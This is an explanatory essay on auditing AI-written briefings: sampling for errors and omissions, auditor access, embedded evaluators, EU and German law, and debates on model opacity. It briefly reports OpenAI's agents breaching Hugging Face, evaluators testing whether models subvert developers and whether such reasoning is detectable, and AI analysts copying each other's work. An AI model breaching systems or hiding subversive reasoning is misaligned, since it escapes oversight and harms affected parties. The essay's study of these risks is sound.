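The formula assumes that errors are independent, but they tend to cluster. One misread page can make several claims wrong, and a difficult subject can produce errors throughout a briefing. The AI Overviews in the audit by Xu and colleagues averaged about 13 claims. If the unsupported claims had been spread at random, about 22% of overviews would have had none, but the actual figure was 42%. Differences in the overviews' length may explain some of that gap.

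Suppose every claim is wrong in 2% of briefings and the rest have no errors. An auditor who checks one claim from each of 149 briefings has a 95% chance of finding an error. An auditor who checks 149 claims from only ten briefings has an 18% chance, because all ten will probably be free of errors.

Real clusters are less extreme. Statisticians allow for them by dividing the sample size by the design effect, $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of claims from each briefing and $\rho$ measures how similar claims in the same briefing are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (all right or all wrong together). If $\rho$ is 0.2, ten claims from each of six briefings give about as much information as 21 independent claims. If the auditor finds no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is then about 13% instead of 5%. It is usually better to check a few claims from each of many briefings.

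An auditor who checks a purely random sample also spends most of the time on minor details. Suppose a year's briefings contain 2,000 claims, of which 100 are main conclusions. A random sample of 149 claims would include only seven or eight of them on average. The auditor could instead check all 100 conclusions and a random 100 of the other 1,900.

The results then need weighting. If four of the 100 conclusions and two of the 100 other sampled claims are wrong, the raw error rate is 6 out of 200, or 3%. But the two errors in the second group represent about 38 errors among the 1,900 lesser claims, so the estimate for all 2,000 claims is 42 errors, or 2.1%. The auditor should report the 4% error rate for conclusions separately.

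### A second sample for omissions

To find omissions, the auditor needs a second sample, drawn from the sources. For a research briefing, the auditor could pick findings and limitations at random from the documents, check whether each one appears in the briefing, and consider whether any that are missing would change the conclusion. The documents should come from an independent search as well as the system's log.

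For a consultation, the auditor can read randomly chosen answers and look for points the summary doesn't cover. By the same formula, if 1% of answers contain a serious objection that the summary omits, the auditor has to read 299 answers for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, or 427 if the auditor recognises such an objection only 70% of the time.

Two reviewers should decide independently whether each missing point matters, before they see each other's answers or an automated judge's.

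### What checking costs

Some people in the survey by Kelley and colleagues said they don't check because checking would defeat the purpose of using AI, which is to save time. Whether they are right depends on what the check covers.

A method that is faster per claim can make the whole audit take longer. At the speeds and detection rates in the experiment by Irons and colleagues, an auditor looking for an error rate of 2% would need about 2.6 hours with full articles, 1.7 hours with passages, and 2.6 hours with AI explanations. The explanations save time on each claim, but the auditor has to check almost twice as many. Passages would lose some of their advantage because people using them wrongly rejected more right answers, which someone has to recheck.

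These times are also too low for real briefings, because the participants had the relevant article in front of them. The experiment had no group that extracted the answers by hand, so it can't show how much time the AI saved overall.

As a rough example, suppose a briefing has 200 claims from 40 documents, and an analyst would need 40 hours to research and write it.

| Task | Assumption | Hours |
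|---|---|---|
| Check every claim | 3 minutes each | 10 |
| Read the documents for omissions | 15 minutes each | 10 |
| Search independently for missing documents | | 5 |
| Total | | 25 |

An organisation that checks only the claims appears to save 30 of the 40 hours. One that also looks for omissions saves 15, not counting the time it spends on corrections. Much of the apparent saving therefore comes from not reading the sources, and reading them is how an analyst would learn that two important evaluations were missing.

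Sampling helps less with a single briefing than with a large collection. If four of the 200 claims are wrong, the auditor has to check 105 of them for a 95% chance of finding even one of the four, and may still miss the other three. For a large collection, the sample size needed hardly depends on the total number of claims. The 213 claims in the earlier example would be enough for a product that produces a million claims a day, provided the auditor draws them from many different answers.

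Several councils could therefore share the cost of auditing a product they all use. Each would still need to check the main conclusions of its own briefings, because an overall error rate of 2% doesn't show which claims are wrong.

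## Who may inspect these systems, and what the law requires

Several councils could split the cost of an audit, but paying for it wouldn't give them access to the rejected search results or the model's weights. The provider holds those and usually decides who may see them. Auditors can answer different questions with each kind of access.

| Access | What an auditor can do with it | What it could settle about the speed-limit briefing |
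|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Ask questions and open the links | Whether the sources support the three claims |
| Programming interface with a fixed model version | Supply the documents and repeat a request hundreds of times | Whether the model would have used the two missing evaluations if it had received them |
| Logs | Follow the searches, rankings and cut-offs of one run | Why the two evaluations are missing |
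| Weights | Calculate token probabilities and record activations | Which documents made a sentence more likely |
| Staff and internal documents | Ask why a rule exists and whether anyone tested it | Who chose to keep only three results, and whether they knew what that would exclude |

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors should have access to a model's weights and internal calculations, as well as "outside-the-box" information such as code, documentation, training data and the developer's own test results. An audit that only sends queries from outside can find only the faults those queries happen to trigger, and reveals little about their causes. For summaries, a page describing the search settings may often be more useful to an auditor than the weights.

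### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026 two leading developers began letting outside evaluators work on their premises. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had begun receiving employee-like access. Anthropic wants to be publicly accountable for its safety decisions, but some of the evidence could help attackers or is commercially sensitive, so it shows that evidence to evaluators instead of publishing it.

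Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and much the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without Anthropic's approval, and the company can require redactions only in limited areas, such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR may also describe what kind of material it had to remove and whether it thinks the removal was justified. If METR couldn't do this, readers couldn't tell a trivial redaction from one that removed the main evidence. Other evaluators get less, and SecureBio, a biosafety nonprofit on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, needs permission to publish.

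A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Six people from Apollo will work at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), while Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's publication terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but an unfavourable finding is not sufficient grounds. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

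Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but thinks it falls short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, made a similar complaint in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

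The complaint about staff seems the most serious, because outsiders rarely know in advance which engineer to ask. For example, an auditor who doesn't know that a system drops every result after the third can't request an interview with the person who set that limit.

These evaluators look for signs that models work against their developers, and test whether safeguards would catch it. One of Apollo's four questions is whether reasoning relevant to such subversion would be detectable. The answer may affect how far anyone should trust a chain of thought, but these teams do not audit summaries for problems such as missing caveats.

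An earlier inspection shows that access doesn't guarantee a thorough reading. After OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), there was so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' outputs were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The inspectors were relying on AI summaries with the same faults as the ones in this audit. (Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.)

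### Europe's rule on AI-written text

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires an organisation to disclose when an AI system has generated or manipulated text that the organisation publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest. The organisation need not disclose this if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. A separate exception covers some law enforcement uses.

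Suppose a council in the EU published a briefing like the one on speed limits. If nobody had reviewed it, the council would have to label it. If an officer had checked the three links and the council took responsibility, it could probably publish the briefing without a label, even though the two evaluations were missing. The article doesn't specify how thorough a review must be, or require the publisher to show readers evidence of it. The exception makes sense for a newspaper whose editors rewrite a draft, but it also covers an organisation whose reviewers approve nearly everything.

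Article 50 also requires companies that provide AI systems to make sure people know they are dealing with one, unless that is obvious, and to mark generated text so that software can detect it. Neither duty requires the companies to tell readers which sources the system used.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. Amendments that EU lawmakers negotiated in 2026 kept that date for labels on published text but gave providers of existing systems a few more months to add machine-readable marks.

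The Act's logging duties are stricter but apply only to high-risk systems. These systems must record events automatically, and both the provider and the organisation using the system must keep any logs they control for at least six months. High-risk uses include deciding who is eligible for public benefits and trying to influence how people vote, but not summarising news or writing a general policy briefing. The 2026 amendments delay the duties for most listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

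The European Commission can also evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether its provider complies with the Act or to investigate serious risks at EU level. A misleading summary of one town's road injuries would be unlikely to justify an evaluation. The Commission can request access to the model through a programming interface or to its source code.

A voluntary code of practice on marking and labelling accompanies Article 50. The law firm Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) argues that the code's emphasis on transparency and risk management supports treating search companies as intermediaries rather than authors. This argument seems weak, partly because the piece confuses this code with a separate one for general-purpose models. A rule about how to label a text also doesn't settle who is liable if the text is false.

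### Who answers for a false overview

German courts have begun to settle that question without relying on the AI Act. In January 2026, someone searched Google for a Munich publisher's online shop and the German word for "scam", which autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overview began with "Yes" and accused the publisher of subscription traps and frequent name changes. It cited a law firm's warning, which was about other companies and didn't mention the publisher.

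On 28 May 2026 the Munich regional court, LG München I (2026), granted most of the injunction that the publisher and a subsidiary had requested. Each breach could cost Google up to €250,000. Under German law, a search engine that merely lists other people's pages normally has to act only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation. The court held Google directly responsible instead, for several reasons:

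- The overview answered the question in its own words and structure, so it was more than a list of results.
- It made statements that appeared in none of the linked pages.
- Only Google could influence the AI and its algorithms.
- People can use the web without AI Overviews, so the reasons for protecting search engines don't carry over.

Google argued that users can follow the links and know they shouldn't trust AI blindly. The court replied that whoever makes a statement isn't normally excused just because others can disprove it. The overview was complete in itself and gave no sign that it might be unreliable, so readers had little reason to check it. The court added that overviews would be much less useful if people had to open every link, which is consistent with evidence that people rarely open them.

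The court also said that Google could have compared the overview with the pages behind it, as researchers already do for thousands of overviews. It left open whether Google has to do this before anyone complains, since the publisher had complained twice. But the court saw no reason to limit the check to obvious violations after a complaint. Under such a limit, the publisher might have had no remedy, because the linked websites hadn't made the false statements and couldn't be ordered to withdraw them.

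Under the judgment, Google can in principle invoke freedom of expression for its AI overviews, but the court gave it less weight because an algorithm's output doesn't express anyone's conviction and the opinions in the overviews rested on false factual claims. Security Management, a trade magazine, overstated the ruling when it reported that statements in AI overviews have no free speech protection. Google told reporters that it would appeal and that the decision wasn't final.

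Other courts are divided. Grünecker reports that on 1 June 2026 a Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair competition claims over AI search results, reasoning that users understand them as summaries of other websites. This doesn't directly conflict with the Munich ruling, because the claims were of a different kind, but the two courts disagree about what readers understand. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) lists rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm that are closer to Munich's. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which could settle part of the question.

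In September 2026 a court in Aachen followed the Munich court in a case about Google's AI Mode. An AI Mode answer had attributed another professor's criminal conviction to a doctor, and Google twice refused to act. According to *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026), the court said Google would have discovered the mistake by putting the doctor's objections to its own AI. The court had better evidence, including the doctor's sworn statement and its own knowledge of the criminal case. A model that agrees with a complaint may just be following the suggestion in the question, as models often did in the hint experiments, so a provider should also check the sources.

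These rulings protect people and companies whose reputations suffer. They don't cover a false figure about speed limits, which defames nobody, or a missing evaluation, which isn't a statement. The courts also didn't order Google to keep a record. Pfitzer advises people to save a screenshot with the search terms, date and time, because the answer may be different next time.

### Attribution and data for researchers

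The UK's Competition and Markets Authority has treated AI search as a question of Google's market power. In January 2026 it proposed requiring Google to attribute publishers' content properly in AI results and to let publishers keep their content out of AI Overviews. Better attribution would help readers find the original article, but wouldn't show whether the article supports the AI's sentence or influenced it. Opt-outs could also leave fewer sources to choose from, and if several good newspapers left, an overview might give a poorer account of the news even if it cited the remaining sources perfectly.

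The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request internal data from very large platforms and search engines, but it doesn't help a council officer check a single doubtful briefing. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, which include harm to public debate and elections. Google Search is one of the designated services, so a study of how AI Overviews choose election news could plausibly qualify. A standalone chatbot is covered only if it counts as a very large platform or search engine and the Commission designates it. A company can ask to change a request that would expose trade secrets, but it must propose another way of providing the data.

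### What institutions disclose

UK government policy requires central departments to publish a transparency record for many of the algorithmic tools they use. The record for DSIT's consultation tool, *Consult*, dates from May 2025, before the tool was deployed. According to the record, Consult sorts answers by whether they agree with the proposal before it looks for themes, and the model gives a reason for each theme it assigns. DSIT calls the model's decision-making opaque and relies on officials to review the results, but doesn't report any test of whether the model's reasons are faithful.

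The record includes an early accuracy test. Two policy advisers and the AI sorted 200 answers to each of three questions into themes, and a senior adviser decided which themes were correct. The AI matched the senior adviser 62% of the time, and the two policy advisers did so 70–73% of the time. DSIT describes the AI as comparable to one of them, although by these figures it was at least eight percentage points behind both. The measure gave no credit for partial matches, so all the scores are probably too low.

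An auditor who wanted to repeat the test would have trouble identifying the model. DSIT lists the model's version as "2024-02-01 - API Version", which refers to the interface that software uses to reach the model. GPT-4o wasn't released until May 2024, and OpenAI later offered several versions of it. The department also published the software's code, which is more useful because anyone can read the instructions that shape the themes.

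Newsrooms mostly make their own rules. Lohn and Simon (2025) interviewed 12 senior managers and experts at the *Financial Times* for *Tricky Trade-Offs on a Transparency Spectrum*. Lohn was the newspaper's product director responsible for AI, which gave the researchers unusual access but also a reason to see its practices favourably. The newspaper could review the final draft, but only to protect sensitive information.

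The *Financial Times* labels its use of AI more prominently when there is less human oversight. Panels review proposed uses, and the editor promised in 2023 that an internal register would record all newsroom experiments. Suppliers' contracts require some labels. For example, readers of AskFT, a chatbot that answers from the newspaper's archive, see a notice that they are dealing with an AI system from Anthropic.

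It is less clear whether a journalist reviews the four-point summaries on some articles before publication. A footnote in the paper defines them as unreviewed, while a caption marks them as human-reviewed. The newspaper was introducing its first feature without a human in the loop at the time, so practice may have been changing. Under the EU rule, whether a summary needs a label could depend on whether it was reviewed.

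Labels can also mislead. Some test readers who saw an AI tool on a page assumed AI had written the whole article. One manager at the company estimated that at most a couple of hundred of its 3,500 staff had read the detailed guidance on responsible use.

A government that buys reports can set its own terms. In Australia, Deloitte disclosed its use of GPT-4o only after an outsider found the invented references, so buyers have good reason to ask beforehand. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency publishes model contract clauses on suppliers' use of AI. If a clause requires only disclosure, the buyer learns that a model was used but not whether it helped reach a recommendation. To find that out, the buyer would also need the drafts, searches and prompts.

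### Labels, records and explanations

| Rule or practice | Who has to follow it | What they have to provide |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, published text | Organisations publishing AI text without editorial review | A label |
| AI Act, logging | Providers and users of high-risk systems | A record, though not a public one |
| AI Act, right to explanation | Organisations using most kinds of high-risk system to make decisions about individuals | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
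| Munich and Aachen rulings | Google | None of these, but it must stop repeating the false statements |
| Digital Services Act | Designated platforms and search engines | Existing data, for approved researchers |
| UK transparency record | Central government departments | A description of the tool |
| *Financial Times* rules | Its own staff | Labels for readers and an internal register |
| Embedded evaluators | Developers that agreed to take part | Access, which leads to a public report |

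Of these rules, only the right to an explanation requires anyone to explain a result. It applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as the refusal of a benefit. A resident who dislikes a new speed limit couldn't use this right to find out why an assistant recommended the limit. Even where the right applies, an organisation could describe the system's role accurately without knowing which factors produced the output.

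### What developers want to keep secret

Developers object that wider access would expose trade secrets and users' private data, and could help attackers. They also worry that a competitor could collect enough of a model's chains of thought to train its own model without paying for the original research.

These are good reasons not to publish everything, but weaker reasons to refuse access to a small number of auditors. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought that customers can't see. The companies then approved which non-public information METR could disclose. An auditor who reads a few hundred chains on a provider's premises also sees far too little text to train a rival model. Casper and colleagues proposed similar safeguards, such as secure rooms, restricted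 software and legal penalties for leaks.

The companies' approval protects secrets, but it also limits readers to the evidence a company has agreed to release. Apollo has the right to explain how redactions affect its conclusions, which helps, but readers still can't judge the missing evidence themselves.

Researchers who want thousands of people's conversations need anonymised data and strict controls to protect privacy. Privacy is a weaker objection when a council asks for the log of its own briefing, because it would mostly receive its own prompts and a list of public web pages.

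The strength of the trade secret objection also depends on what the auditor asks to see. A model's weights may have cost billions of dollars to produce, and anyone who stole them could run the model without the developer's safeguards. The speed-limit log, by contrast, would have contained five document titles and a note that the software had passed along the first three. A provider could give a customer that log without revealing its ranking formula, which it might want to keep private.

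## Whether the reasoning must be seen if the claims can be checked

If an auditor can check a briefing's claims against their sources, developers may not also need to reveal how the model reasoned. The speed-limit briefing doesn't test this well, because a search log was enough to explain the fault. A second invented briefing provides a harder test.

A labour ministry asks an assistant to brief the minister on a new study of a minimum-wage rise in a region called Westmark. The study found that restaurants employed as many people after the rise as before. The briefing correctly reports this and notes that two earlier studies found no job losses. It omits two others, which found that employers cut their staff's hours and hired fewer teenagers. The log shows that the model received all five studies. Every claim in the briefing is supported, but a minister who reads it will probably conclude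 that a higher minimum wage does not harm employment.

### How an idea arose and how it is justified

Philosophers of science distinguish the context of discovery, in which someone comes up with an idea, from the context of justification, in which people examine the reasons for believing it. Experiments that confirm a molecule's structure are just as strong if the chemist first saw that structure in a dream.

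Duede (2022) uses this distinction in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* to argue that scientists can work with opaque neural networks without weakening their results. In one of his cases, mathematicians suspected a link between a knot's geometry and an algebraic property called its signature. They trained a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, and three of the measurements mattered most to its predictions. The mathematicians used these to form a conjecture, found exceptions, revised it and proved the result with a proof that doesn't depend on the network.

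In another case, a neural network predicted the locations of earthquake aftershocks much better than existing theory did. Scientists compared its predictions with known physical quantities and found three that explained nearly all the variation in the predictions. They could then improve the theory and justify it with ordinary physics.

Like the theorem, a supported claim in the minimum-wage briefing can be checked without seeing the reasoning behind it. The ministry can open the Westmark study, and the study's finding is no weaker if the assistant picked it because of its title.

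The comparison with a proof doesn't hold for the briefing as a whole. A missing step makes a proof fail, and a careful reader can find the gap, but a reader can't tell from reading the briefing that two studies are missing. Duede also limits the argument to outputs that guide further work, and agrees that opacity is a problem when people treat an output as a finding in its own right or base a high-stakes decision on it. An analyst could safely use the briefing as a reading list, but the minister is using it as an account of what the evidence shows.

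### Whether AI faces a double standard

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that people ask more of algorithms than of each other. A loan officer can give reasons for refusing an application, but the real cause may have been a first impression, and people are often wrong about their own motives. Zerilli and colleagues support a right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions, but think the explanation should usually cite beliefs and aims, as people do when explaining themselves to each other, rather than describe the system's internal workings. Bonezzi and colleagues, whose research Emma Young (2022) described for the British Psychological Society, suggest that people demand more of algorithms because they wrongly think they understand human decisions.

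Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, prefers to compare AI with specialists. A patient without similar training couldn't fully follow a doctor's reasoning, yet can reasonably rely on the diagnosis. In Ross's view, people want transparency mainly as a sign that a process is trustworthy, and they may be able to establish its trustworthiness in other ways.

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, reply with the example of a Boeing 737 Max crash that killed 189 people. Software pushed the plane's nose down after a faulty sensor sent the wrong angle. Saying that the system "believed" the plane was climbing would be accurate, but it would leave out the design's flaw, which was its heavy reliance on one sensor. People can inspect and change software more easily than a brain. Günther and Kasirzadeh think this makes people more responsible for what software does,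 and so justifies a higher standard by default. The cut-off in the speed-limit briefing was a flaw of this kind, and an explanation in terms of what the assistant "believed" about the evidence would never have led the council to it.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts that people are opaque but argues that their opacity is stable and similar from person to person. A ministry knows that a tired official may skim the last report and a partisan one may leave out an inconvenient result, so it can design checks for both. But a model might neglect a study because of the layout of its PDF, which few reviewers would think to check.

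### What Humphreys meant by opacity

Much of this debate relies on a definition in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2008). A process is epistemically opaque to a person whenever they don't know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly those that bear on whether to accept the result. It is *essentially* opaque to them if their nature makes it impossible to know all of these elements. Humphreys was writing about simulations that involve more calculations than any group of people could follow.

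Ordinary opacity can be removed, as it was when someone produced the log of the council's search. A language model's computation may be opaque in the essential sense, but how much this matters depends on which parts of it are relevant. Humphreys notes that even in a mathematical proof, one person may need a step that another considers trivial. The ministry doesn't need to know every multiplication behind its briefing, but it would like to know whether the model left out the two studies because they were weak, because they came last in the input, or because an earlier message revealed the minister's opinion.

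Some philosophers think people can rely on an opaque process as long as it usually gives correct results and experts have tested it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013, updated 2026) calls this view computational reliabilism and describes two objections. One is that software errors may not follow the patterns that ordinary statistics assumes, so a good record on tested cases may not carry over to others. The other is that opacity matters most when someone needs to know how a system fails, which a success rate doesn't show.

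An auditor can record how often a briefing's claims match their sources, but there is no answer key for how much weight the briefing should give to two studies of hours and teenage hiring.

### Judgements and the people who answer for them

Several choices shaped the minimum-wage briefing without appearing in it as claims. The briefing omits two studies and puts the Westmark result first, although that result covers only restaurants. It measures harm by the number of jobs. Hours worked would have been an equally defensible measure, and using it would have made one of the omitted studies hard to leave out.

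Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, argues that scientists use trust to cope with choices like these in each other's work. On this view, trust differs from reliance because only someone who can take responsibility can betray it. Scientists who can't follow a colleague's methods can still trust the colleague to have chosen acceptably, and those who don't understand an instrument can trust the engineers who do. When an AI system is essentially opaque, nobody understands it well enough to be trusted in this way.

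Koskinen also rejects the double-standard argument as it applies to science. Researchers' thoughts are opaque too, but they don't serve as the justification for a result. That justification has to be public. Koskinen agrees with Duede that opacity does no harm when a system only suggests hypotheses.

The minister can ask a human adviser why the study of teenagers is missing, look at the adviser's notes, and hire someone else if the answer is poor. An assistant will answer the same question, but it may just generate a plausible new explanation, and it has no job or reputation to lose. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise argues that institutions must preserve the conditions in which people can demand reasons and take responsibility for their errors.

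Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, thinks Koskinen's standard for responsibility is too strict. Parents are responsible for the damage their three-year-old does even though they don't understand the child's brain, and researchers are responsible for their work even though they don't fully understand their own minds. Developers can test, monitor and constrain a model, so saying that nobody can take full responsibility for it may excuse them too easily. According to Peters, outside checks such as validation, reporting guidelines and independent audits are what make science trustworthy, whether or not it uses AI.

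Peters seems right about responsibility. The Munich court held Google responsible for a false overview partly because Google controlled the system, not because anyone there fully understood it. But the publisher in that case knew the overview was false. The minister can't complain about two studies that nobody has mentioned, so the outside checks have to find them.

### A second analysis instead of an explanation

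The ministry could have someone else summarise the same five studies without seeing the first briefing. If the second summary mentions shorter hours and fewer teenage hires, officials will discover the omission without seeing the model's reasoning. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) argues that tracing a system's reasoning helps users identify omissions. It can, but a fresh reading of the studies is probably more reliable here, since a chain of thought may not include what the answer leaves out.

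A second analysis of the same sources can't reveal a study that neither analyst received, such as the two evaluations in the speed-limit case. It also fails when both analysts share a bias. Suppose each has a probability $q$ of leaving out the contrary studies, and the correlation between their mistakes is $\rho$. If the first analyst has left them out, the probability that the second does too is

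$$q+\rho(1-q)$$

If $q$ is 20%, the second analyst will catch the omission 80% of the time when the mistakes are independent, but only 20% of the time when their correlation is 0.75.

Estimates of this correlation for language models are high but hard to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. However, it defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0, so two forecasters who always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors even if they had nothing else in common. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) looked instead at whether each answer was right or wrong. It found a correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model, which made ten copies equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters.

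Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, warns that models may agree only because some questions are harder than others. Suppose two models each get 80% of questions right. If their errors were independent, both would be right or both wrong 68% of the time. But if both always get the easy half right and each gets 60% of the hard half right, they would match 76% of the time with no other connection between them. The ministry's remedy depends on why the models agree. A human analyst may catch errors caused by a bias the models share, but may also err when a study is simply hard to understand.

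A model's errors do more damage when many organisations use it. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites a result by Kleinberg and Raghavan that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still make society worse off, because the failures coincide. Twenty ministries that use one assistant could all leave out the same two studies, whereas ministries with their own economists would probably leave out different ones, and someone might notice the disagreement. This is compatible with Hill's point, since people can fail in familiar ways without all failing on the same briefing.

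### What repeated analyses have shown

Researchers have tested repeated analysis at scale, though on datasets rather than summaries of research. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 agents running on two Claude models the same stock market data and six hypotheses. The agents disagreed much as human teams had in an earlier study, and most of their disagreement came from a few identifiable choices. For trading volume, whether an agent counted dollars or shares explained 95% of the variation in the estimates. But the agents tried a narrower range of methods than people had, and agents running on the same model tended to choose the same methods.

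Reviews by other AI agents barely changed the spread of results. When the agents saw the five top-rated reports, most of the disagreement disappeared, largely because they imitated those reports. In trial runs, agents had also found and copied each other's work, so the researchers isolated them. The ministry should therefore not show the first briefing to the second analyst, and should preferably choose a person or another company's model for that role.

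Disagreement between two analysts doesn't prove that either made a mistake. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) recall in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* that when 29 human teams tested whether football referees gave more red cards to dark-skinned players, 20 found significant evidence of bias and nine didn't. In their own experiment, AI analysts reached opposite conclusions from the same data even in runs that an AI auditor had judged sound. Analysts given the strongest instructions to find support for a hypothesis reported support 34 to 66 percentage points more often than analysts told it was implausible.

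The experiment also partly tests whether seeing the process helps, because the auditor read each run's full transcript and code. The auditor rejected 53–57% of the runs instructed to seek confirmation and 21–23% of the others. Reading the transcripts therefore exposed many bad analyses, but the instructions still affected the conclusions of the runs that passed.

In pilot runs, some AI analysts reproduced the published answer from their training instead of analysing the data. A second analysis could easily fail to reveal this. If two models reproduce the same well-known conclusion about minimum wages from training, their briefings will agree, and the agreement will look like confirmation.

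An auditor can reduce the risk by assigning the analysts different positions. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) found that agents with opposite assigned beliefs often drew opposite conclusions from the same data. The ministry could ask one assistant to make the best case for a higher minimum wage and another to make the best case against it. The second assistant would be more likely to cite the two missing studies.

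### When the process matters more

A middle position is that the larger the share of judgement in an output, the greater the need to see the process that produced it. This fits San Pedro's argument in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that opacity comes in degrees.

| Output | Judgement involved | What the ministry would need |
|---|---|---|
| The Westmark employment figure | Almost none | The page with the figure |
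| A summary of the Westmark study | Which limits to mention | The whole study |
| A briefing on all five studies | What to include and how to weigh it | The studies, the log and a second analysis |
| Advice to raise the minimum wage | How much higher pay matters compared with lost hours | All of these, and reasons that a named person will defend |

One objection is that nobody can reliably tell in advance which steps involve judgement. The cut-off after the third search result did, though it looked like a technical setting. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) reports that when Bertran and colleagues sorted 1,120 items from AI analyses using a fixed list of choices, about a third didn't fit the list. In one example, a decision outside the list changed the conclusion. A ministry that classified its briefings beforehand would probably get some wrong.

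The position also requires the most insight into conclusions that rest on many small judgements, which are the hardest to trace inside a model. The written reasoning may omit what mattered. Someone who accepts the double-standard argument could add that legal systems have the same problem with judges. They require judges to give written reasons and let a higher court review the case, but they don't try to examine the first judge's mind.

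That is a sensible approach to a single briefing if the second analyst is independent, but it is less satisfactory if the ministry plans to keep using the assistant. A second analysis can restore the two studies to this briefing, but it won't show why they went missing or whether the next briefing, on pensions, will have the same fault. Schliesser (2026) makes a similar point in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, which says that investigators can often trace an air crash to its cause from the flight recorder and the wreckage, but that it is much harder to trace a language model's mistake.

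Officials could test possible causes by changing the input and repeating the request. But they would first have to think of the right cause, and even an unreliable chain of thought is a good place to look for candidates.
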